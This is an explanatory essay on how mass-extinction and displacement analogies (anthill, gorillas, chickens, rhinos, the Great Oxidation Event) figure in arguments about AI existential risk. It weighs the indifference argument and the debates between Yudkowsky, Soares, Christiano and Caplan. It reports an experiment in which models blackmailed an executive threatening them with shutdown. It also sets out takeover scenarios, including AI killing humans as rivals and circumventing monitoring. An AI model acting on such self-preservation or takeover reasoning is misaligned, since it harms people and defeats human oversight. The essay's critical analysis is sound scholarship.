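# Mass-extinction and species-displacement analogies in arguments about AI risk

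## Three comparisons and what they are meant to show

Extinction analogies in the debate over artificial intelligence compare humanity's future to earlier cases in which one form of life wiped out or crowded out others. Writers who think advanced AI could cause human extinction use them mainly to answer the objection that a machine would be dangerous only if it hated people, or at least wanted to rule them. In the cases they pick, whatever did the damage bore its victims no ill will. Three comparisons come up often: a builder who floods an anthill, humans who have driven other animals into decline, and microbes that filled the air with oxygen.

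The physicist Stephen Hawking told the anthill story in October 2015, in reply to a teacher who had asked what to tell students about AI. UPI (2015) reported the exchange, and the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* reproduces the answer. Hawking wrote that the real risk is competence rather than malice. Someone who runs a hydroelectric project is "probably not an evil ant-hater", but if an anthill stands where the water will rise, the ants drown. In the version told by Max Tegmark, also a physicist, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the builder discovers the anthill just before turning on the water and goes ahead. This builder knows about the ants, so they die because of indifference rather than ignorance. Both versions illustrate the indifference argument, which holds that a powerful AI that gives human survival no weight would end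 humanity while pursuing something else. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in a much-quoted sentence about the atoms in a human body.

The comparison with other animals draws on history instead of a thought experiment. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical parallels for AI risk, argues that humans dominate the Earth because their intelligence lets them outcompete stronger but less clever species, and that an AI that could out-plan humans might treat them as casually as they have treated other animals. The biological process is displacement, in which a species declines or disappears because another takes its resources or habitat. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo illustrates how far humans have spread at the expense of other species with data that put humans and their livestock at 95 percent of the mass of all mammals. Gorillas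 are a common example. They are close relatives of humans and physically stronger, but their survival now depends heavily on human decisions about land and hunting.

The oxygen comparison refers to the Great Oxidation Event, the first lasting rise of oxygen in Earth's atmosphere, about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, gave off oxygen as waste. In the popular account, which Grist's *When a species poisons an entire planet* follows, iron bonded with the oxygen at first. Once the iron and other minerals could absorb no more, oxygen built up in the water and air and poisoned microbes that could not tolerate it. *Climate Change Is The Birth Of AI*, a blog essay in the voice of a future historian, describes AI as the second life form whose waste caused a mass extinction, meaning the loss of a large share of all species in a geologically short time. Unlike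 Tegmark's builder, cyanobacteria changed the conditions other life depended on simply by living, with no project and no knowledge of what they were doing.

In each story, extinction, or a step towards it, is a side effect of some other activity. The stories differ in the kind of AI they bring to mind.

The anthill comparison suggests a single superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a 2026 bill in the US Congress, uses a broader definition that includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, but the gap between a builder and an ant is much wider than that. The comparison also suggests a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want, though it need not be hostile. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization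 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists misalignment with human intent or values as one of several routes by which people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

The oxygen and animal-displacement comparisons fit more easily with a multipolar AI economy, in which many AI systems, firms or states compete and none controls the whole. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes in detail how such an economy might kill people. Companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Firms that hold back fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated firms, in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade with one another faster than banks or regulators can follow, until together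 they need nothing from the humans outside. Goods are cheap and plentiful for a while. Then farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and the machines do not, gradually run out. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, but the ending is the same because the pressure to produce does not depend on which firm takes which step. No single AI in the story seizes power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

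### How an argument by analogy is built

An analogy becomes an argument when someone draws a conclusion from it. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets out the usual form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A known case, the source, resembles an unknown case, the target, in certain respects. The source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. Unlike a deduction, the argument can have true premises and a false conclusion.

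Bartha's stock example is Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 for life on other planets. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, both turn on an axis, both have at least one moon and both obey gravity. Earth supports life, so Mars may support it as well. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science whose 1966 book shaped most later work on the subject, would write such an argument in two columns. The anthill comes out like this:

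| | Source: builder and ants | Target: AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | The builder is far more capable than the ants | The AI is far more capable than humans |
| Shared feature | The project takes the ground the ants live on | The AI's project takes resources humans live on |
| Shared feature | The builder gives the ants' survival no weight | The AI gives human survival no weight |
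| Feature carried across | The ants die | Humans die |

Hesse used "horizontal" for the similarities across a row and "vertical" for the relations down a column, which connect the upper entries to the bottom one within a single case. In the ant case, the vertical relation is that rising water drowns ants when nobody moves them.

Astronomers can check the premise in Reid's argument that Mars orbits the sun, but nobody can yet check the upper entries in the AI column of the anthill analogy, because they describe a system that does not exist. The argument therefore has to be conditional: *if* an AI had these features, humans would die. The analogy cannot show whether any AI will have them.

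The number of similarities is a poor guide to an analogy's strength, though some textbook rules come close to recommending that we count them. Peter Achinstein pointed out in 1964 that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody should infer that congruent lines do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and present-day Mars is frozen too, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, which makes early Mars the more promising candidate for it.

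Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, compare an electric circuit to a plumbing system, although wires look nothing like pipes. So the fact that people do not resemble ants is not by itself an objection to an analogy between them.

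Hesse's remedy was to require that the shared features cause the inferred feature, or at least tend to occur with it for a causal reason. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could work in the target. Hesse added that an analogy fails once someone shows that the target lacks an essential property of the source. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, but Hesse held that this analogy failed when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

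Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. They would rule out analogies in mathematics, which has no causal relations, and Benjamin Franklin's prediction that metal points would attract lightning. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred a thirteenth, without knowing what connected them. Bartha's own account keeps the core of Hesse's idea in two requirements. The first, *prior association*, is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one. The second, *potential for generalisation*, is reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference known to block it.

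The causal version is the one that matters for the comparisons with AI, because they are all about what caused an extinction or a decline. Applying it to gorillas means asking what it was about humans that endangered them, which the bare comparison leaves out. If the answer is that humans needed land and could take it, the critical features are a need for something the other species depends on and the power to get it, and the argument depends on whether an AI would have both. If the answer is instead human population growth or hunting for meat, the AI case must have a different set of features, or others with the same effect. That humans and gorillas are both primates is irrelevant in either case, unless it explains why they wanted the same land.

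### Explaining, proving a possibility, supplying a base rate

People draw these comparisons for different purposes. For example, a common argument in the debate is that humans are more intelligent than gorillas, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans do. A speaker can use this comparison to explain an idea, to prove that something is possible, or to help estimate how likely something is. The evidence needed differs considerably between these uses, even when the wording is the same.

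The gorilla comparison can serve as an explanation for a listener who cannot see how intelligence turns into power. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but humans control the forests where gorillas live. This use requires only that the listener know enough about gorillas and humans to learn from the comparison, and come away with an accurate version of the speaker's claim about AI. The claim itself needs other evidence, just as a teacher who explains voltage with water pressure does not offer the pipes as proof of anything about electricity.

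A possibility proof is a case that shows something can happen, without showing how likely it is. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* gives an example from the history of science. Eighteenth-century naturalists disagreed over whether a species could go extinct at all, until Georges Cuvier settled the matter with a single good case, mammoth fossils. The gorilla sentence can serve as a possibility proof against the claim that a more intelligent species never endangers a less intelligent one unless it means to. For that, it must be true that gorillas have declined, that humans caused much of the decline, and that they did so largely in pursuit of other things. If the dispute is about extinction itself, the speaker needs a species that humans did wipe out, such as the dodo, because gorillas are still alive.

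Even then the proof covers only animals. To extend the possibility to AI, the speaker must also meet Bartha's second requirement, that no known difference blocks the connection. The resulting conclusion is modest, that the AI case is worth taking seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article distinguishes this sense of "plausible" from "probable to some degree" and warns that translating one into the other is hard. In an 1860 letter, Charles Darwin claimed little more for his comparison of natural selection with the work of breeders. He wrote that it made the hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify testing it against the facts.

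A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases that a new case is taken to belong to. Someone who says that gorillas show what *usually* happens to the less intelligent species is relying on a base rate, whether or not they give a number. This is the most demanding use of the comparison. It requires a rule for which species belong in the class, and the rule must not depend on how each species fared. It also requires a count of every species that fits, including rats and dogs, which have done well around humans, and the many species that humans have hardly affected. With invented numbers, if 200 species fit the rule and 30 died out, the base rate is 15 percent. Gorillas would count as survivors so far. Finally, it requires a reason to put humans and a future AI in the same class as these pairs of species, which is Hesse's causal question again.

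*Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases where a similar pattern did serious harm. Such a list can show that many such failures are possible, but it cannot provide a base rate, however long it is, because choosing cases for their harmful outcomes excludes those in which the stronger party did no harm.

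## The argument that indifference is enough

Nine years before Hawking's anthill analogy, Yudkowsky wrote in a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it can use your atoms for something else. The chapter was published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press.

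The sentence comes from a passage about molecular nanotechnology, machinery that would build things molecule by molecule and make copies of itself. Yudkowsky imagined a very fast AI acquiring it about a week after working out how proteins fold. The AI could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and people would survive only if it took into account how this would affect them.

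The idea was circulating by 1999. On a mailing list, Billy Brown doubted that a superintelligence would care about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Nick Bostrom (1999) replied under the subject line *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asking why not. He argued that if it were better off with our atoms, "however slightly", everyone could end up dead, unless people had made sure it was ethical. Brown (1999) answered two days later that moving matter in bulk would seem agonisingly slow to a mind running a trillion times faster than a human one, and that it would probably leave for somewhere with more extreme physics, such as the surface of a neutron star.

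Tom Chivers, a science writer, used the opening of Yudkowsky's sentence as the title of a book about the people who worry about AI, with the subtitle *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*. Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) quotes Chivers as saying that the probability of the danger is small, but too large to ignore. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the title for readers unfamiliar with the sentence: a superhuman AI whose values had not been carefully aligned with human ones might wipe people out as a by-product of pursuing whatever it did value. The title includes only the denial of malice, since the threat comes at the end of the sentence, and Crowley recalls that "loads" of people took it to mean that AI was good. The book was later renamed.

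In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect AIs to put resources into strange goals of their own, without ill will towards anyone. The emphasis has shifted since 2006. When the podcaster Spencer Greenberg asked for the basic argument in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that "we die as a side effect" of an AI rearranging the world, and did not mention an AI using people's atoms.

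### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI has goals, and they give human survival no weight.
2. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy.
3. Humans consist of matter and energy, and need a supply of both to live.
4. The AI is able to take what humans consist of or need.
5. Nothing makes it stop.

If all five hold, and the AI takes enough, humans die. Hatred appears nowhere in the list.

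The premise about matter and energy is the least disputed. It rests on what AI theorists call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. Soares gives the examples of sunlight and computers, since an AI with more of either can usually get more of whatever else it wants. Even the economist Bryan Caplan, who rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion in 2016, answered this step with the single word "Agree". It is also a biological fact that humans are made of matter and need a supply of it.

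The claim that an AI could take what it wanted is more open to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which will beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI starts without hands, factories or land. Even Stockfish would lose to a good player if it had only a king and pawns. The book therefore has to explain how an AI could get from thinking to physical power. In the route AI Frontiers describes, an AI earns or steals money and persuades people to act for it, then breaks into the systems that run infrastructure, and eventually controls robots.

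In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky used this premise more cautiously. He treated unlimited power as "a conservative engineering assumption", meaning that a design is wrong if it would hurt people given unlimited power, whether or not the AI ever gets that power. An engineer can accept this without believing that any AI will take over the solar system. The 2025 title is a forecast that depends on the premise being true.

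Several things might make an AI stop, including a human defence, a rival, or some benefit to itself from keeping people around. One reader of Caplan's blog suggested that AIs would live in a society of AIs, with a police force to catch the dangerous ones. Another reader, Mark Bahner, asked which human police force protects squirrels, cockroaches or bacteria. The question is fair, because AIs that police one another would be protecting AIs. They would protect humans too only if some of them had a reason to, and that depends on what AIs care about.

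The argument therefore depends most on the premise that the AI's goals give human survival no weight at all. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, argues that even a faint preference for sparing humanity would be enough for a superintelligence to do so, because it would take so few of its resources. In the post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares defends only the step from indifference to death and does not claim to have ruled out such a preference. When commenters pressed the point, he agreed that the full case needs "a key further piece of argument", namely that AI is unlikely to care about us at all.

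Yudkowsky and Soares look for that piece in how companies train AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's outputs look right, and they argue that this selects for good behaviour during training without determining what the model will pursue once it has more options. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar came with energy. Humans later invented sucralose, which has the taste without the energy. On the book's companion page, *Its Favorite Things*, they conclude that AI is unlikely to care about humans "even a small amount". Soares also doubts that a little care would be enough, since people cared somewhat about wolves and over time bred them into dogs. Whether any of this is right depends on facts about machine learning, so stories about ants or dams are not evidence for or against it.

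### Raw material, obstacle, side effect

Yudkowsky's sentence mentions only one way an AI could kill people, by using them as raw material. Soares's 2023 post describes two more, and they differ in the goals the AI must have and in what might protect people from it.

Soares first argues that an AI could burn the biosphere for energy and so do everything else slightly sooner. Living things store energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. Soares estimates, from memory of an old calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere would release about as much energy as a square metre of sunlight supplies in ten days. That energy would be available only once, but Soares thinks an expanding AI would still want the head start, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

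Brown's old objection applies here, because the sun has vastly more energy than all the forests. Soares replies that the AI can have both. On this view, the biosphere is worth harvesting if it yields more energy than the harvest takes, which is Bostrom's "however slightly" again. That test is too easy to pass, because harvesting also takes robots and time. A robot that is stripping a forest cannot be mining an asteroid, and Brown's point about fast minds was that they also lose a lot by waiting. An AI that can copy itself and build more robots can partly avoid this problem, since some of them can stay and work on Earth.

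Human bodies would still come near the bottom of any list of resources. Eight billion people at 50 kilograms each weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Christiano, commenting on the post, called the gain from harvesting the whole biosphere a rounding error next to what an AI could gain by industrialising without regard for the human habitat. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence gives one of the weaker reasons to expect human extinction.

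Soares's next reason is that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be a serious rival to the first even if people on their own were not. He argues that killing humans would be easier than making everything robust against whatever they built next, or than monitoring them, since they would try to subvert the monitoring. An AI that reasoned this way would kill people deliberately. It would not hate them, but it would have to pay close attention to them, which is not what most people mean by indifference.

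How plausible this is depends on how strong the AI is. Christiano finds it most likely with a weak AI, which might have no other way to stop people from threatening it, and thinks that a very powerful one could protect itself with a trivial share of its resources. Another commenter estimated that providing several superintelligent police officers for every living human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans fed. So the argument requires an AI that is strong enough to kill everyone but weak enough that guarding them is a burden. An AI could well be in that position for a time, perhaps just after a takeover, but that period might be short.

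Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic placed sixteen models from the major labs in a simulated company, gave them access to its email and threatened them with shutdown. Most of them tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The executive was an obstacle to them in the sense Soares has in mind, and nobody's value as material played a part. The scenario was contrived, and blackmail is much less serious than killing, but the result is evidence that some models will act against a person who stands in their way.

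People could also die as a side effect, even if the AI had no use for their bodies and no fear of what they might build. Soares's example is a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that captures its light, which would freeze Earth even if the AI had no plans for the planet. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a much more important and more believable danger, because machines that grow as fast as they can would wreck the climate. In either case, as with the cyanobacteria, the deaths would not have to be intended.

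This version of the argument relies on indifference more than the others do. An AI would need a reason to collect human bodies or to see humans as a threat, but it could ruin the climate simply because it had no reason to avoid doing so, and an AI that gave humans no weight would lack the most obvious reason. Being harmless might save people from an AI that was worried about rivals, but it wouldn't protect them if the machines' waste heat made the planet unliveable.

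However, an AI that killed people as a side effect could leave survivors, while one that killed people on purpose would have a reason to look for them. One commenter on Soares's post estimated the chances of mass death and extinction separately, giving a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone. The commenter later lowered the first estimate to about 20 percent.

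Christiano thinks the most probable reason for humans to die after an AI takeover is fighting among several powerful AIs. A few days' lead could decide which of them ended up with most of the resources, so an AI might strip the planet even if it would have spared people in peacetime. Christiano considers it less likely that humans would die because an AI "literally doesn't care at all" and kills them for resources. Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for long fights over resources. If Christiano is right, AIs could cause human extinction even if some of them gave humans a little weight, and the strict premise that AIs give humans "no weight" would matter less than it does in Soares's account.

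### Whether the argument needs the ants

Hawking's dam illustrates death as a side effect, and writers still use ants to make the point. Soares compared humanity to "ants dying under skyscrapers" in the interview with Greenberg. In June 2026, Chatonsky described people who build a house on top of an ant nest and feel nothing towards the ants, which are simply in the way.

The ant story doesn't support the premise that an AI would give humans no weight, because whoever tells it decides what the builder cares about. Chatonsky states the danger more loosely, writing that an AI need only value something "more than it values our wellbeing". This condition is much easier to meet, but human deaths follow from it less reliably. A family that wanted a house more than they wanted the ants to live might still build it a few metres to the left, if they cared a little about the ants and the move made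 almost no difference to them.

Ants are also an odd symbol of extinction, because they are doing well. A commenter on Caplan's blog quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used ants to argue the other side. He said that people are much smarter than ants but do not exterminate them, apart from the few that invade their homes, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. Ants as a group have survived human indifference partly because buildings cover only some of the ground they live on. Hawking's reservoir would have to flood every anthill on Earth to illustrate extinction. A Dyson sphere would do the equivalent to humans, and a ruined climate might, but the case for expecting either depends on physics and on guesses about how fast an AI's industry would grow.

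Yudkowsky does not rely much on such images either. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, an interviewer asks why an AI would not mostly ignore people, as people mostly ignore other animals. Yudkowsky replies that "all these things are just metaphors", and that this one breaks down because humans, though smarter than chickens, are not smarter than natural selection. He seems to be making the same point Soares makes about cows, which is that people keep them partly because they cannot yet rearrange a cow's matter into something more useful to them, and a superintelligence would not have that limitation.

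The argument does not depend on the ant analogy, because every premise can be stated without it and is no less likely to be true. A speaker who drops the analogy does lose a quick answer to listeners who assume that a dangerous machine must be angry.

### Caplan's reply

Caplan's exchange with Yudkowsky is useful because the two agreed on so much. Yudkowsky had listed four claims and asked Caplan which of them he denied, and Caplan replied on the blog EconLog in March 2016. The first claim was that intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are "not automatically nice". The second was a version of the sentence about atoms, this time about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The third was that AIs might gain ability very fast, or end up far ahead of humans, or both. The fourth, his conclusion, was that unfriendly AI is a critical problem.

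Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice and fully accepted the paperclip point. He disagreed about rapid gains, siding with Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky in a long debate over whether an AI's abilities would grow explosively. Caplan also thought the conclusion did not follow, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice, humans included. He called not being automatically nice "a flimsy reason to worry" and thought Yudkowsky needed to show that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he thought the AIs no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

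Caplan is right about the logic, since AIs could be "not automatically nice" and still be "nearly always nice". The 2016 list does little to rule this out because it lacks evidence for the premise that an AI's goals would give humans no weight. Yudkowsky and Soares later tried to supply that evidence with their account of training.

But a reader named John pointed out that Caplan had conceded a lot by agreeing about the paperclips. If almost any goal gives an AI a reason to take what people need, someone can build a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government. Another reader added that every large program has bugs. Programmers usually recover by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, but they couldn't restore the world that way.

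Caplan's comparison with people and governments also assumes some balance of power. A third reader pointed out that humans are nice to one another partly because they depend on one another, and an AI that did not need people would lack that reason. Even a cruel government needs soldiers and taxpayers. Caplan's lack of worry therefore depends heavily on rejecting the claim that AIs could end up far ahead of humans. To support that rejection, Caplan cited Hanson's side of the debate and doubted that self-driving cars would arrive within ten years. Both points are mainly about how *fast* AIs would improve. Soares has since told Greenberg that runaway self-improvement is "not central at all" to the case, because AIs that became much smarter than people more slowly would be just as able to reshape the world. To answer Soares, a critic has to argue that AIs will never get far ahead, which is harder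 to defend than the view that they will not do so suddenly.

Self-improvement has also become harder to dismiss. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) objected to Yudkowsky and Soares that no existing architecture had shown an autonomous capacity for it. Chatonsky reports that in February 2026 OpenAI described one of its models as "instrumental in creating itself", after using it to debug its own training and diagnose its own test results. People were still in charge of that process, so it does not refute the objection, but it is a step toward what Caplan thought implausible.

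Not all of the record supports Yudkowsky. In the comments under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky said it would be a shock if an AI matched humans on everything an hour's conversation can test and ordinary life were still going on two years later. Chatonsky says a machine first quietly passed the Turing test, in which it has to pass for human in conversation, in 2024, and ordinary life has gone on since. Yudkowsky's version of the test was stricter than the usual one, so the prediction has not clearly failed. If it does fail, that will count against Yudkowsky's view of how quickly disaster would follow, but not against the five premises, none of which sets a date.

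## The comparison with displaced species

The anthill story does not support the premise that an AI could take what people need, because the storyteller assumes that the builder can build the dam. The history of humans and other animals is better evidence. If people decide where gorillas may live because people are cleverer, a machine cleverer than people might decide where people may live.

Writers were making this comparison long before there was a computer to worry about, and they have drawn very different conclusions from it.

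### From Butler's horses to Hinton's chickens

Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published an early version of this comparison in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. His letter to the Press newspaper in Christchurch, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals, and that the pocket watch might one day drive the clock to extinction. He wrote that people were building the creature that would succeed them as ruler of the earth. He thought machines were acquiring a power of self-regulation that would serve them as intellect had served humans, and that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

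Butler thought this might be quite pleasant. Machines would need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring, so they would look after people as a farmer looks after a herd, but could not eat them. He saw that this argument would weaken if machines could one day reproduce without human help, though he thought that day very remote. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, also stresses that Butler's machines would take good care of people only while they relied on them. The later history of the horse shows why this condition matters. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks had taken over their work, not because people had turned against them.

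At the end of the letter, however, Butler called on people to destroy every machine immediately. He added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge took the next major step in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by explaining why intelligence brings power. He wrote that animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge expected machines to run such experiments much faster still. This explanation supplies the causal link that Hesse required of an analogy. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good had hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that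 such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison in economic terms. His version reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted it in the Wired article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Moravec held that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. He argued that in a completely free market, robot companies competing with one another for matter, energy and space would bid up the prices until humans could not afford the necessities of life, even though the robots had seized nothing.

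Moravec expected some limits on the market, however. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), human voters tax the robot industries and live on the proceeds, and the companies have the law built into their software. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of Moravec's later book *Robot*, notes that he offered the Persian Gulf oil states as a model for this long retirement. Unrestrained competition would happen in space. But Moravec did not think the arrangement would last. In passages from *Robot* quoted in *Disquieting transhumanism* (Fehlinger, 2001), he writes that an entity in space that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", and that something from space will eventually come back to harm the people on Earth.

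Gorillas became the standard example with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and human fate would come to depend in the same way on a superintelligence. The comparison leaves open whether that fate would be good or bad. WUNC's commentary on the book (2014) described gorillas as relying on human goodwill, with illegal hunters on one side and conservationists on the other. Bostrom also pointed out that humans have the advantage of making the first move, whereas gorillas had no say in the design of humans.

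The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the comparison "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and Russell asks how the gorillas feel about it now. The problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Because it includes the loss of autonomy, the problem would remain even for a gorilla living safely in a well-run reserve.

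The AI researcher Richard Ngo did the most to turn the image into an argument, which he called the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Ngo warned that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. He traced human dominance to the complex societies and advanced technology that intelligence makes possible, rather than to individual cleverness alone. In his conclusion, he broke the argument into four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will by default conflict with what people want, and such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

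Little of the argument, as Ngo lays it out, rests on the comparison with animals. How humans have treated other species is relevant to the last step, from superior intelligence to control. It doesn't help us judge whether an AI will have large-scale goals or whether those goals will conflict with ours, because humans already had goals.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, has often made this comparison. Rollo reports that Hinton thinks a less intelligent species would find it inherently difficult to control a more intelligent entity. On a podcast in June 2025, Hinton suggested that anyone who wants to know what life is like without being the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. That August he gave an exception, saying that a baby controls its far more intelligent mother because evolution has made her unable to ignore its crying. This shows that the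 more intelligent party's motives can determine who controls whom, but nobody has yet found a way to give an AI a mother's motives and be sure that they will last.

### Control, mistreatment and extinction

Hinton's chicken analogy and Bostrom's gorilla analogy suggest different outcomes for humans. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, with more than 20 billion alive at any time. Most of those raised for meat on industrial farms live for only a few weeks, in crowded sheds. Gorillas live much better when people leave them alone, but both gorilla species are critically endangered. A speaker can use either animal to say that humans would be in trouble, and leave the audience to decide what kind.

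| Animal | Do humans control its fate? | How do humans treat it? | Has it died out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Largely | Some people hunt them and others guard them | No, though both species are critically endangered |
| Chickens | Almost entirely | Badly, on most industrial farms | No, they are extremely numerous |
| Horses | Largely | Anything from cruelty to devotion | No, though numbers fell steeply in many countries after engines replaced them |
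| Western black rhino | Yes, in its last decades | Poachers killed it for its horn | Yes, though other black rhinos survive |

Every row supports the claim about control, and the comparison probably can't show more than that with any confidence. Control is compatible with very different outcomes, sometimes for the same animal. Mountain gorillas, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, numbered about 250 in the early 1980s and more than 1,000 by 2018, because guards, vets and money from tourists kept them alive. People had the power to wipe them out throughout that period, but more people came to want to save them and got better at doing it.

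People keep chickens in bad conditions because it makes meat and eggs cheaper. For an AI to mistreat humans in the same way, it would also have to want something that only living humans could provide, or that they could provide at a competitive price. It is hard to say what that would be once machines can do all the work. Vinge nevertheless thought that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He found some of the cruder physical abuses implausible, but described a future in which larger machines use minds roughly equal to a human's as components, some of them only for signal processing. The victims in that future would be successors to humans or copies of them, not the flesh-and-blood people whom Hinton compares to chickens.

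To cause extinction, the stronger party has to go further and leave no survivors anywhere. It is less likely to do this to a species it finds useful. People's appetite for chicken makes chickens' lives miserable but also ensures that there will be more chickens, so Hinton's example, taken literally, counts against human extinction. The horse is a more worrying example, because a useful animal can stop being useful when its owners find a substitute. Horses at least had admirers who kept them for sport and company after the work ran out.

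The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is unusually frank about how little the comparison settles. His shortest version has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and values it as a way to prompt an intuition. The vagueness is useful because "scary" covers the gorilla, the chicken and the rhino without choosing among them, whereas the conclusion that everyone will die depends on the rhino comparison in particular.

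### What killed the rhinos

In an April 2023 essay for Time, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Max Tegmark wrote that humans drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had other plans for their habitats and horns, not because they hated rhinos. Defenders of the comparison who responded that year to *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues, also described the decline of rhinos as a side effect of human objectives that happened to conflict with rhino survival.

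The animal in question was a subspecies of the black rhino, and its last known population lived in northern Cameroon. Surveyors found none there in 2006, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared it extinct in 2011. The number of black rhinos of all subspecies fell from around 65,000 in 1970 to fewer than 2,500 in the mid-1990s. The main cause of the collapse was poaching for horn, though farms and settlements also took some of their land, and colonial hunters had shot many of them earlier. Buyers in East Asia wanted the horn for traditional medicine, and those in Yemen wanted it for dagger handles. Practitioners of Chinese medicine prescribed it mainly for fevers, and the belief that Asian customers wanted it as an aphrodisiac is largely a Western mistake.

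A recent experiment of sorts confirms that rhinos are now in danger because of their horns rather than their land. Managers of some reserves around Kruger National Park in South Africa sedate their rhinos and saw off the horns, which does the animals little harm because the horns grow back. Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*, found that poaching fell by about 78 percent where managers did this, even though the rhinos kept the same land, habits and modest intelligence.

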